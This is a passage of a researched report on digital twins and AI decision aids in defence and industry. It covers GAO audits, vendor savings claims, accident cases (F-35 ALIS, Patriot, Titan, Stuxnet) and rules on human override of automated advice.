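The US military has been trying to predict equipment failures for more than 20 years. The Department of Defense issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the services had made limited progress until recently. They had pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. (Predictive maintenance includes simpler statistical methods as well as full twins, and GAO did not separate them.)

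Part of the reason lay outside the software. A forecast that a pump will fail in 18 days is of little use to a crew that can't order a replacement until the pump breaks. GAO found that the services had begun to let units order parts ahead of need. Defense News (2022) also highlighted the audit's finding of little support among ordinary maintainers. A maintainer who believes a forecast may still be unable to act on it, so the lack of support doesn't necessarily show distrust of the forecasts.

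Officials told GAO about cases in which predictions had improved maintenance and possibly prevented accidents with Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters. They admitted that their experience was limited, and the services generally had no measures for evaluating the results. GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had completed nine:

| What GAO asked each service to do | Recommendations | Completed |
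|---|---|---|
| Put one office in charge | 4 | 4 |
| Write an implementation plan | 4 | 3 |
| Set measurable goals | 4 | 1 |
| Monitor and report results | 4 | 1 |

The services have therefore done most of the organisational work but little of the measurement. The Navy completed one recommendation in each of the table's last two rows, and now tracks figures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and average time between failures. The Army expects its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in the 2027 financial year.

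Even the Navy's figures will need careful interpretation. If a squadron's repair time falls from 20 hours per flight hour to 18 after it starts using forecasts, the cause could be the forecasts, newer aircraft or easier missions. If the Navy introduced forecasts in some squadrons a year before others, it could compare the two groups over that year. The later squadrons would provide a baseline, which most accounts of predictive maintenance lack.

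### Testers who cannot get the twin

Independent testers are supposed to find out whether a weapon works before the forces rely on it. If the manufacturer has built a digital twin of the weapon, the testers need access to it so they can run more tests than they could on a real range and check the twin itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that US defence policy does not fully provide for this access.

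GAO compared Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies, including giving testers access to digital twins and digital threads (shared design records). The Pentagon's main policies for development testing and operational testing do not state whether testers will have access to either. Its digital engineering policy directs programmes to explain how they will use digital tools, but includes no process for testers to request access while a programme is being planned. GAO examined documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that they had adopted the practices.

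*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that Air Force officials had trouble getting data for the T-7A training jet in time, and that cybersecurity requirements made it difficult to transfer large files. A testing team can't use data that arrives months late to decide what to test next.

The Army has had more success with digital models of its vehicle test ranges. Its officials told GAO that they can simulate far more runs than they could drive, including runs in weather different from that day's conditions at the range. These models help testers but don't advise anyone in the field. GAO uses "digital twin" loosely to mean a virtual representation of a product, so the term can include a model of an unbuilt aircraft.

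The audit covers rules and plans, so it can't show that better access would have led to better weapons. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft, the Secretary of Defense ordered changes that include modernising test infrastructure but also reducing test oversight. GAO did not assess whether the changes would help.

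In a January 2026 report, GAO found that the Navy already uses digital assets to meet some testing requirements but has no cohesive plan for developing and maintaining them. The Navy had also not decided how to replace the ageing ship on which it tests self-defence systems. It needs results from live tests to validate digital models of a ship's defences, so if the test ship retires without a replacement, the Navy will depend more on its models and have fewer ways to check them.

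### Savings in cooling and chemical plants

Industrial operators can measure some benefits more easily than armed forces can, because energy meters run continuously. The best-known example is cooling at Google's data centres. From 2016, neural networks trained on a site's own sensor readings predicted how different settings would affect energy use and recommended the best ones to the operators. This system was closer to the National Academies' definition of a digital twin than any of the military planning aids, because it combined live data, predictions and decisions about a particular plant.

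In 2016 Google reported that the recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Two years later it reported that operators had learned from them but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The company then let the software change the settings itself, within safety limits and with operators able to take back control, and reported average savings of about 30%. In 2022 its researchers reported smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, from trials at two other sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls.

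These are vendors' figures, and they depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatt-hours a week for cooling in warm weather and 80 in cool weather. If an operator installs the software as the weather turns cool, a before-and-after comparison will show a 20% saving even if the software does nothing. A good test would compare periods with similar weather and computing loads, or alternate between the old and new controls. The percentages apply to cooling alone. If cooling accounts for a tenth of a site's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling reduces the site's total use by 3%.

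In 2022, AI from the company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, after training on a simulation. The plant later adopted it permanently. Yokogawa reported that the AI used 40% less steam than operators adjusting the valves by hand. This too is a vendor's figure, and a plant that already had good automatic control would probably save less.

Operators carried out the recommendations behind Google's 40% saving, while the other savings came from software that acted by itself. The figures suggest that the models found better settings than existing methods, but they don't show whether operators could tell good recommendations from bad. They also don't include a false-alarm rate, because the software chose settings rather than warning of faults. An operator using a fault-warning twin would want to know how many machines it stopped unnecessarily as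 well as how many failures it caught.

### When practitioners follow advice

Google's operators said they did not want more advice because it was too much work to apply. If a twin updates its recommendation every few minutes and saves a little energy each time, an operator has to keep adjusting valves for a benefit she may barely notice. She could reasonably ignore good advice, but a measure of reliance would count this as an error.

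Battle managers in the DASH trials could treat the software's output as a draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had been sceptical at first, but that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her something to build on. She trusted the tool more after seeing that it was useful and imperfect. Relying on it with that understanding is healthier than believing it is always right, provided that she can find what is wrong or missing in its plans.

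Fear of harm can lead people to reject a system completely. The War Zone describes an earlier US trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which a pilot switched off the assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. That flight does not show whether he was right to override it.

Some automated gun turrets in Ukraine can in theory engage drones by themselves, but crews rarely if ever use this mode. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that technicians and users found it immature and largely ineffective because there was not enough good data to train it. Remote operators aim the turrets instead. The crews are judging from combat experience and have a strong incentive to use anything that works.

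These accounts suggest several reasons for ignoring a machine: the effort of using it, a lack of spare parts, fear, and poor performance. Better explanations on a screen would address few of them. But they are individual accounts and interviews, some selected by press offices, so they don't establish how common each reason is. Researchers could learn more by surveying crews about particular recommendations soon after the crews accept or reject them, then comparing the answers with the outcomes.

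### Speed, readiness and integrated data

Military decision aids can be useful because they save time, even if they aren't better than people at every decision. A commander who has ten rough plans after a minute can discard most of them, improve one and still act before an opponent has finished a first plan. Staff who spend less time collecting figures have more time to question them. If software can rerun a plan quickly, staff can also revise it when a port closes or a bridge collapses.

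CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, makes this argument by pointing to the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used such tools to improve how it directed artillery and air strikes. A 2024 study for the centre by Emelia Probasco reported that the corps, with about 20 people, had matched the targeting performance of a cell of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET thinks similar aids could improve ammunition supply and shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions, but accepts that they would bring new risks.

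That hundredfold reduction would be hard to dismiss even if much of it came from better communications and 20 years of other changes. But the comparison is between exercises and a war, and it measures the output of a targeting process, not whether the targets were correct. The DASH results also support the claim about speed, since every sprint with published figures showed a large gain.

Proponents can also point to the poor state of existing equipment. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that mission-capable rates have declined because of maintenance delays, parts shortages and too few trained staff. GAO (2026) described two decades of degraded readiness in testimony that March. A twin that could show a short-staffed crew which of 20 aircraft needed attention first would be valuable even with a fairly high error rate. However, a forecast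 can't supply missing parts or mechanics, so the units that are worst off may benefit least.

Based on his observations and conversations in Ukraine, Sylvia argues that the country's digital systems have contributed more to its operational successes by bringing data together than by applying AI to it. His main example is DELTA, which began as a shared picture of the battlefield and now also supports targeting and planning. He writes that planning tools that suggest courses of action show promise, but they help only where there is enough relevant data, staff who understand a model's limits, and a model good enough to be useful under those conditions, a combination he found to be rare.

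This is one analyst's judgement, not a measurement of how much each technology contributed, and it conflicts with the proponents' claims less than it may seem to. Transportation Command could build 33 applications in two weeks because Maven had already brought its data together, and the best DASH tool did well after its developers had cleaned up the inputs. Part of what officials credit to AI may therefore be the benefit of having good data in one place. To separate the two effects, a trial would need three groups: one with the old systems, one with integrated data, and one with integrated data and AI advice. The chemical plant experiment made this kind of comparison by adding one tool at a time, but the DASH reports describe no group that had integrated data without AI advice.

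In 2024 the National Academies heard that publicity about digital twins outweighed the evidence of success. Evidence for the speed of AI planning tools has since become much stronger, but the judgement still seems right for twins that advise operators. The military aids with the most impressive figures are not twins, the armed services have hardly begun to measure what maintenance forecasts achieve, and most of the savings figures for industrial systems come from the companies that sell them.

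The Air Force may already have data on whether AI advice improves decisions. In a DASH trial in July 2026, software recorded how crews performed with and without the companies' tools, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The official account claims that the tools can significantly speed up decisions but gives no performance figures. Publishing how many plans each crew approved, and how many of those were viable, would show whether the advice made decisions better as well as faster.

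## Accidents and overrides on record

Accident investigators can demand logs and question witnesses, so their reports often give more detail than trials or surveys about what an operator saw and decided. Audits can provide similar detail about overrides that ended safely. Four well-known cases concern a fighter jet's maintenance records, an air defence missile, a submersible's hull and a uranium plant.

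These systems were older automation or monitoring software that mostly applied fixed rules, not AI-driven digital twins, so nobody can use their error rates to predict those of a modern twin. They also gave bare signals, without the fluent explanations that swayed people in the drone experiment. But their operators were in much the same position as a twin's user, because they had to act on a computer's picture of something they could not fully inspect. The same causes of error can also mislead a twin: missing records, rare events, alarm thresholds taken from different equipment and falsified readings.

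### Flyable aircraft marked as unfit

The F-35 fighter depends on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to manage its maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Certain parts have an electronic record that includes how much longer they can stay in use. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft may fly only if ALIS holds the record of every such part installed in it.

Users at all five US bases that auditors visited for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) said that records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should stay on the ground, often when maintainers knew they had installed the parts correctly and the aircraft was safe. Over six months in 2019, one base had between 0 and 400 record problems a week. Many of the gaps came from the supply chain. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one base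 in June 2018 had no electronic record.

The maintainers usually had time to check the signal against the aircraft and their own notes. At all five bases they kept separate records because they did not always trust ALIS, and one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. Squadron leaders could then decide to fly anyway. At one base they commonly did so with more than 20 wrong or missing records on an aircraft, although the practice varied by base and by type of part. The alternative was to ask the contractor to resolve the problem, which sometimes took months. One base reported that unresolved requests, mostly about part records, had grounded its aircraft for 9,262 hours in a year, equivalent to one aircraft being grounded for slightly more than the whole year.

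Many of these overrides were probably right, because the maintainers had evidence that ALIS lacked. But looking at a part shows only whether it is the right one and properly installed, and the missing record was needed to show how many hours it had left. Small risks also add up, so if each of 20 missing records had a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to a worn-out part, the chance that at least one did would be about 2%.

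Users also warned GAO that if squadrons keep ignoring false alerts, they may one day ignore a real one. One commander generally made his maintainers resolve data problems before a flight, but said his squadron would fly without the data in wartime. Both policies can be right, because cancelling a flight does far more harm in a war than in training.

In 2014, GAO asked for measures of ALIS's performance. According to GAO's later updates, by September 2024 the Pentagon still had no method for measuring how ALIS affects the fleet and had set no date for moving to its replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's review of the 2025 financial year, still treats ODIN as a future system and expects software from ALIS to move onto it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software*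 (2026) reports a $47.6 million order to the F-35's manufacturer that includes work on the transition, and describes ODIN as faster, smaller and more secure. These improvements are useful, but ODIN will have the same gaps as ALIS if suppliers keep delivering parts without records.

### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

The crews of Patriot, a US air defence system, had far less time. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and the control station displays the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

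Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, identified by the US Army as a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. One aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. British investigators reported in 2004 that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and that its training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

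Two independent checks should have protected the aircraft. The first was an electronic identification system, in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. The board found that this system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The second was information from other radars, including those on ships and surveillance aircraft. The board found that the military lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, so a battery could be "very much alone". Some batteries had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters.

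An aircraft's failure to answer an identification query is weak evidence that it is hostile when the identification system often fails. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If 1% of the friendly flights had failed to answer, 410 would have been silent, about 46 for every missile. A crew would have needed strong evidence from a silent object's speed and course to conclude that it was a missile.

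A system can make very few mistakes and still be dangerous, as the same figures show. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But friendly fire made up 18% of its engagements, which is consistent with two cases out of 11, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls that rate unacceptable. With only nine real missiles to engage, the Army would have needed fewer than one such shootdown in about 450,000 sorties to bring the rate below 1%.

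The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's design was a poor match for conditions in Iraq, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew cannot examine each target. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

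More control alone might not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, a threat icon on the screen and no reply to the identification signal, so they had little independent evidence to justify an override. The board's other recommendations, to repair the identification system and improve the shared picture of the airspace, therefore matter at least as much. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give a crew reason to doubt a threat classification of anything flying along one.

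A Patriot crew that took an extra minute over every target might have spared both aircraft but let a missile through. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also found that the incidents generally involved complex chains of failures, often with too little data to establish the exact causes. Automation bias plausibly contributed, but the board did not prove that it did.

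### A warning in the Titan's data

OceanGate, the owner of the submersible Titan, had 11 months to act on a warning before the vessel imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Eight acoustic sensors monitored the hull for sounds of cracking, and 16 strain gauges measured how much it deformed under pressure.

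During a dive, the pilot saw a coloured bar for each acoustic sensor. Software counted "hits" (bursts of sound above a set intensity) and turned the bar yellow at 30 hits and red above 50. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that the system had no audible alarm because OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, opposed one. Staff on the support ship could not see the readings during a dive. No pilot aborted a dive because of a warning from the system.

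On 15 July 2022, near the end of dive 80, people inside the Titan and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. OceanGate's director of engineering saw afterwards that some strain readings had shifted and told Rush, but neither had the expertise to interpret the change. Rush concluded that the submersible had probably moved in its frame. He said, "Let's dive again and see what happens," according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

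| Dive | Date | Greatest depth | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 76, 79 | 3–14 July 2022 | 3,840 m | Strain changed in proportion to depth |
| 80 | 15 July 2022 | 3,840 m | The same, until a burst of sound and a jump in strain near the surface |
| 81, 82 | 19 and 22 July 2022 | 3,840 m | Strain no longer in proportion to depth near the surface |
| 83 | 23 July 2022 | 2,954 m | The same as in dives 81 and 82 |
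| 88 | 18 June 2023 | 3,363 m | Data lost in the implosion |

OceanGate missed the change because it plotted strain against time. A submersible sinking at 33 metres a minute reaches 300 metres in about nine minutes, while one sinking at 25 metres a minute takes 12, so the same healthy hull produces a different curve on each dive. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, which removes this variation, and the curves from before and after the bang clearly differed in the top 500 metres.

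The hull's response changed only when the vessel was near the surface, which suggested that two layers of the cylinder had separated. Separated layers can move differently under low pressure, but high pressure makes them behave much like an intact wall. Damage through the hull's whole thickness should have changed its response at every depth. The wreckage supports the separation explanation, because the NTSB found signs of rubbing and worn material between two layers, which must have built up before the implosion.

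The coloured bars never gave a warning, for several reasons. OceanGate had based the thresholds on an earlier, cracked hull and on small models, all made by different methods from the final hull. It had never tested a hull of the new type to failure, so nobody knew what one would sound like as it weakened. In digital-twin terms, the alarm was working outside its training domain. The count also restarted from zero on each dive. Three of the eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing even during the bang, and the U.S. Coast Guard concluded that they were not working. A Boeing engineer testified that a hull could buckle without triggering an alert, and the NTSB thinks the Titan probably failed by local buckling.

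An independent inspection would have been difficult. Staff said that ultrasonic scanning was impractical or impossible, a coating covered the outside of the hull, and a liner hid the inside. A quick external look found nothing, but damage between layers would not have been visible from outside. OceanGate could still have removed the liner, taken the Titan out of service, or replotted its existing data with almost no effort.

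The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have withdrawn the Titan immediately after dive 80. The U.S. Coast Guard likewise found that the company should have analysed the monitoring data and acted on them in 2022. The data may not have been enough to predict when the hull would implode, because it survived two more full-depth dives and, the NTSB believes, then suffered further damage of unknown origin. OceanGate had left it outdoors during a freezing winter and towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open ocean.

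In 2018 a consultant wrote to OceanGate that the system should be able to detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe, but a University of Washington engineer later testified that it was suited only to judging the hull's condition between dives. The evidence from dive 80 supports the engineer's view. It is unknown whether the pilot saw a warning on the last dive.

A digital twin of the hull might have exposed the damage by comparing the measured strain with the strain expected at each depth. The mismatch would have appeared in the first few hundred metres of dive 81. But a twin built on OceanGate's stress analysis could have shown a large safety margin on every dive. That analysis assumed perfect geometry and predicted that the cylinder would withstand pressure down to about 7,500 metres. OceanGate made two small models to test the new design. One imploded at 2,800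 metres, and the company stopped the test of the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. OceanGate then changed the manufacturing method without testing a new model.

### False readings from an attacker

Unlike the first three cases, this one involved deliberate deception of the operators. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, interfered with centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. Iran has published no full investigation, so the usual account rests mainly on outside experts' analysis of the program. Estimates of the damage run to about 1,000 centrifuges.

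For months, nothing on the operators' screens gave them a reason to suspect a problem. Their independent evidence was that machines kept failing while the readings showed them as healthy. An instrument whose data bypassed the infected computers could have revealed the contradiction much sooner.

A twin that received only the false readings would also have reported healthy centrifuges. Its forecasts would have matched the readings, as with the reactor system's discrepancy checker and a faulty sensor. An attacker can also choose an error that looks normal.

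A twin could do better if at least one of its data sources had not been tampered with. If an attacker faked normal flow and pressure readings for the ship's pump while it ran much too slowly, a power meter on a separate circuit would show that the motor was using too little electricity for that flow and pressure. Software could also check for readings that repeat exactly, because real instruments always have some random noise. However, a twin adds computers and data links that also need protection, and an attacker who can alter the model can alter its advice without touching a sensor.

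### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they seldom show how common it is. Suppose operators override a system 1,000 times and are right 950 times. Of the 50 wrong overrides, five lead to accidents. Investigators will examine those five and find that the operator was wrong each time. Someone who read only their reports might ban overrides, even though 95% of them were right. The same selection can make a good automated system look dangerous, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator follows correct advice.

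Patriot is a partial exception, because the numbers of engagements and flights are known. But the error rate could be given as 18% of engagements or one in 20,000 flights, and neither figure includes occasions when a crew doubted a classification, held its fire and spared a friendly aircraft.

Knowing the outcome can also make a warning look clearer than it was. After an implosion, a loud bang 11 months earlier seems decisive, but other vessels may have made alarming noises and then dived safely for years without anyone writing a report. The Titan investigators had more than hindsight to rely on, because the strain data and the wreckage pointed to the same damage, whereas many investigators have only an operator's memory and a log.

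Uneventful interventions are especially likely to go unrecorded. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that the F-35's logistics system, ALIS, cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended not to mention them afterwards, so the reliability figures do not fully account for them.

A better record would include every recommendation, what the operator did and why, and what happened next. Someone would then have to check a random sample of the uneventful cases, as with the omitted cables at Transportation Command, using larger samples for rarer dangers. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 overridden alerts were genuine, an F-35 squadron would have to trace the history of about 3,000 parts and find none worn out. DOT&E has recommended that ODIN record pilots' resets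 automatically, which would provide at least one of the missing counts.

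## What rules and official guidance require of human override

A Patriot crew in 2003 could in principle refuse to fire, but it had about a minute to decide and little evidence beyond its own screen. Official rules on AI focus on the operator's power to refuse. They contain much less about the time and evidence an operator needs to use that power well, and some do not cover tools that only advise.

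### The EU's oversight duty

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule in the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026. The rule applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their suppliers must design them so that the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations;
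- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

These requirements all concern what an operator must be able to do. Article 14 does not oblige a grid operator, for example, to check any recommendation before following it. It requires such a check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

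*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier might simply add a page about automation bias to the manual, which would inform the ship's chief engineer of the problem but still leave her with only one flow meter. Another article of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

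For infrastructure, the Act lists only AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A twin that protects a compressor on a public gas network would probably count. The same twin in a chemical plant would not fall under this heading, and neither would the ship's pump twin. A twin that only saves energy may not be a safety component. A twin built purely on hand-written physics may not meet the Act's definition of AI, although its advice could be just as wrong.

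The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not protect a battle manager who doubts a plan. A 2026 amendment delayed that protection for other users by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already in service by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, which may be hard to judge for a twin that keeps retraining itself.

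### The US directive on weapons

The main US text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The phrase does not require a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A commander can exercise judgement by assessing the surroundings and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself.

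Allied texts use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the weapon and the situation, but it sets no minimum that an operator can insist on.

The directive covers an advisory tool only if the tool is part of a weapon system. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a maintenance twin, even one for a fighter jet. But its glossary definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, in the full text at AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, includes one that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the targets selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

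| Tool | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Twin that forecasts an aircraft's repairs | No |
| Stand-alone software that proposes battle plans | Probably not |
| Software within a weapon that ranks targets for an operator | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Software that selects targets and directs strikes by itself | Arguably yes, but people usually apply the term to drones and munitions |

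*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, addresses the last row. It proposes a definition that explicitly includes software that commands weapons. A tool that needs a person's approval for every proposal would still fall outside that definition, even if the person approves everything.

The directive sets more practical requirements for the weapons it covers than the word "appropriate" suggests. The services must test weapons under realistic conditions and train operators in their limits. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Supervised autonomous weapons must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which in effect requires that operators have enough time to intervene.

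Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment, do not need this review. A missile defence system such as Patriot would probably be exempt in its automatic mode. The exemption makes military sense, but it removes an extra check on weapons used when crews have the least time.

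The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the phrase about appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

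The memorandum covers advisory tools because it applies to AI throughout the national security agencies. It requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It also tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. That should prevent unannounced updates, but it also means the forces need their own way to stop a faulty system quickly. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

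### Guidance for plants, reactors and aircraft

The most detailed advice for industrial operators is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and instruments that control physical equipment.

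CISA and its partners want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They say plants should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and compare an AI system's expected false alarms with how often real faults occur. By that calculation, only 4.5% of the compressor twin's warnings were right. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

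For advisory systems, the agencies suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. A twin's recommendation for an overhaul would then get the same scrutiny as an engineer's. This suits decisions that can wait a day, but it is too slow for an alarm flood.

The agencies also prefer that plants send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the machinery through the twin. It also means a person has to carry out the advice, so a plant that follows the guidance may have only a digital shadow by the strict definition.

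In February 2025, the US standards institute NIST published IR 8356, a report specifically on security and trust in digital twins. IR 8356 notes that twins attract attackers because they gather many measurements in one place and may allow remote control. It discusses risks but sets no requirements for human override.

Long-standing US nuclear rules allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and a senior licensed operator approves. This goes further than a power to reject a machine's advice. The US, British and Canadian regulators published joint considerations on AI in 2024, but these are advisory. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the US regulator to rewrite its regulations, so the details of the US rules may change.

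In aviation, the AI Act leaves most of the detail to sector rules, which must take the Act's oversight requirements into account. EASA's first AI regulations were still proposals in September 2026.

### The parts of a working override

Together, the texts cover six things that an operator needs. None of the three main texts covers all six well.

| What the operator needs | EU AI Act | US weapons directive | CISA guidance |
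|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can disregard, override, reverse or stop | Can switch functions off; can stop a supervised weapon | Plant controls when AI features are on |
| Independent evidence | Tools to interpret the output | Feedback on the system's status | Other sensors and human senses |
| Time | No explicit requirement | Supervised weapons: enough to prevent unacceptable damage | Warning that problems can escalate unnoticed |
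| Safe fallback | A halt in a safe state | End the engagement or ask the operator | Ordinary automation or manual control |
| Practice | Understanding of limits and automation bias | Training under realistic conditions | Training that preserves manual skills |
| Log | Automatic records, under another article | Auditable technology; data collection in service | Times, inputs and outputs |

The authority to override the twin has to work in practice as well as on paper. If the shipping company demands a written reason whenever the chief engineer overrides the twin, but never when she accepts its advice, accepting is easier. The company could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. It should also say who may reject advice at night, because a junior engineer who has to wake someone for permission may lose the time she needs to act.

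A second person adds little unless they have separate evidence. Suppose two engineers each miss 30% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, only 9% will get past both. If they read the same fouled flow meter, the figure will be closer to 30%. Buying a second meter may therefore improve safety more than requiring a second engineer to sign off.

For an advisory twin, the natural fallback is the method the crew would use without it, such as inspecting the pump at fixed intervals. A stop button may be the wrong fallback because switching off the twin does not affect the pump, and switching off the pump itself could overheat the engine. Similarly, an aircraft cannot stop in flight. The crew therefore needs the old procedures, the tools and a clear rule for when to go back to them. For example, they might stop using the twin's wear forecasts if these miss the measured efficiency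 by more than 3 percentage points for three weeks in a row.

Crews should practise rejecting advice as well as working without it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) recommends that officers routinely contest what a system proposes and keep a non-digital fallback. The idea is plausible, and researchers could test it in a simulator by comparing crews who have practised this with crews who haven't.

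The log should record the operator's decision as well as the machine's output. CISA's example of an audit trail lists times, inputs and outputs. A more useful entry for the ship would read: "Twin advised overhaul now. Chief engineer postponed it until after the strait, because losing both pumps there could ground the ship. Seals found worn." Without the reason, a later analyst might count the postponement as a failure to follow good advice.

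Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes reports after each operation that cover the AI's successes as well as its failures, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

### A time budget

An override works only if the operator can finish it before the harm occurs. In another invented case, the ship's seawater pump starts to fail, but the twin misdiagnoses the fault as a fouled flow meter and recommends continuing at full power. The engine's cooling water is at 80 °C and warms by 2 °C a minute. The engine is damaged at 104 °C, so the engineer has 12 minutes from the start of the fault.

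She could check the twin's explanation before acting, or follow a standing rule to start the standby pump whenever the temperature alarm sounds and investigate afterwards.

| Step | Check first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: water reaches the alarm at 86 °C | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Engineer notices the alarm and reads the advice | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Diagnosis: she compares other gauges | 4 minutes | Afterwards |
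| She decides to override | 1 minute | The rule decides |
| Action: she starts the standby pump | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cooling takes effect | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time left before damage | None; 1 minute too late | 4 minutes |

In the first case, the engineer has the authority to override, reaches the right diagnosis and still damages the engine. Better explanations might shorten the diagnosis, but reading them also takes time. Setting the alarm at 82 °C would save 2 minutes, which is just enough, but it would also cause more false alarms, and she might learn to ignore them.

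The standing rule works because starting a standby pump has little downside and is easy to reverse. It would be harder to justify for shutting down a power station, for example. The crew should also plan for slow response times rather than average ones. If the engineer is at the far end of the engine room and takes 3 minutes longer to notice the alarm, she still has 1 minute under the rule. Only drills can show whether the estimates are realistic, and the drills should include nights and busy periods.

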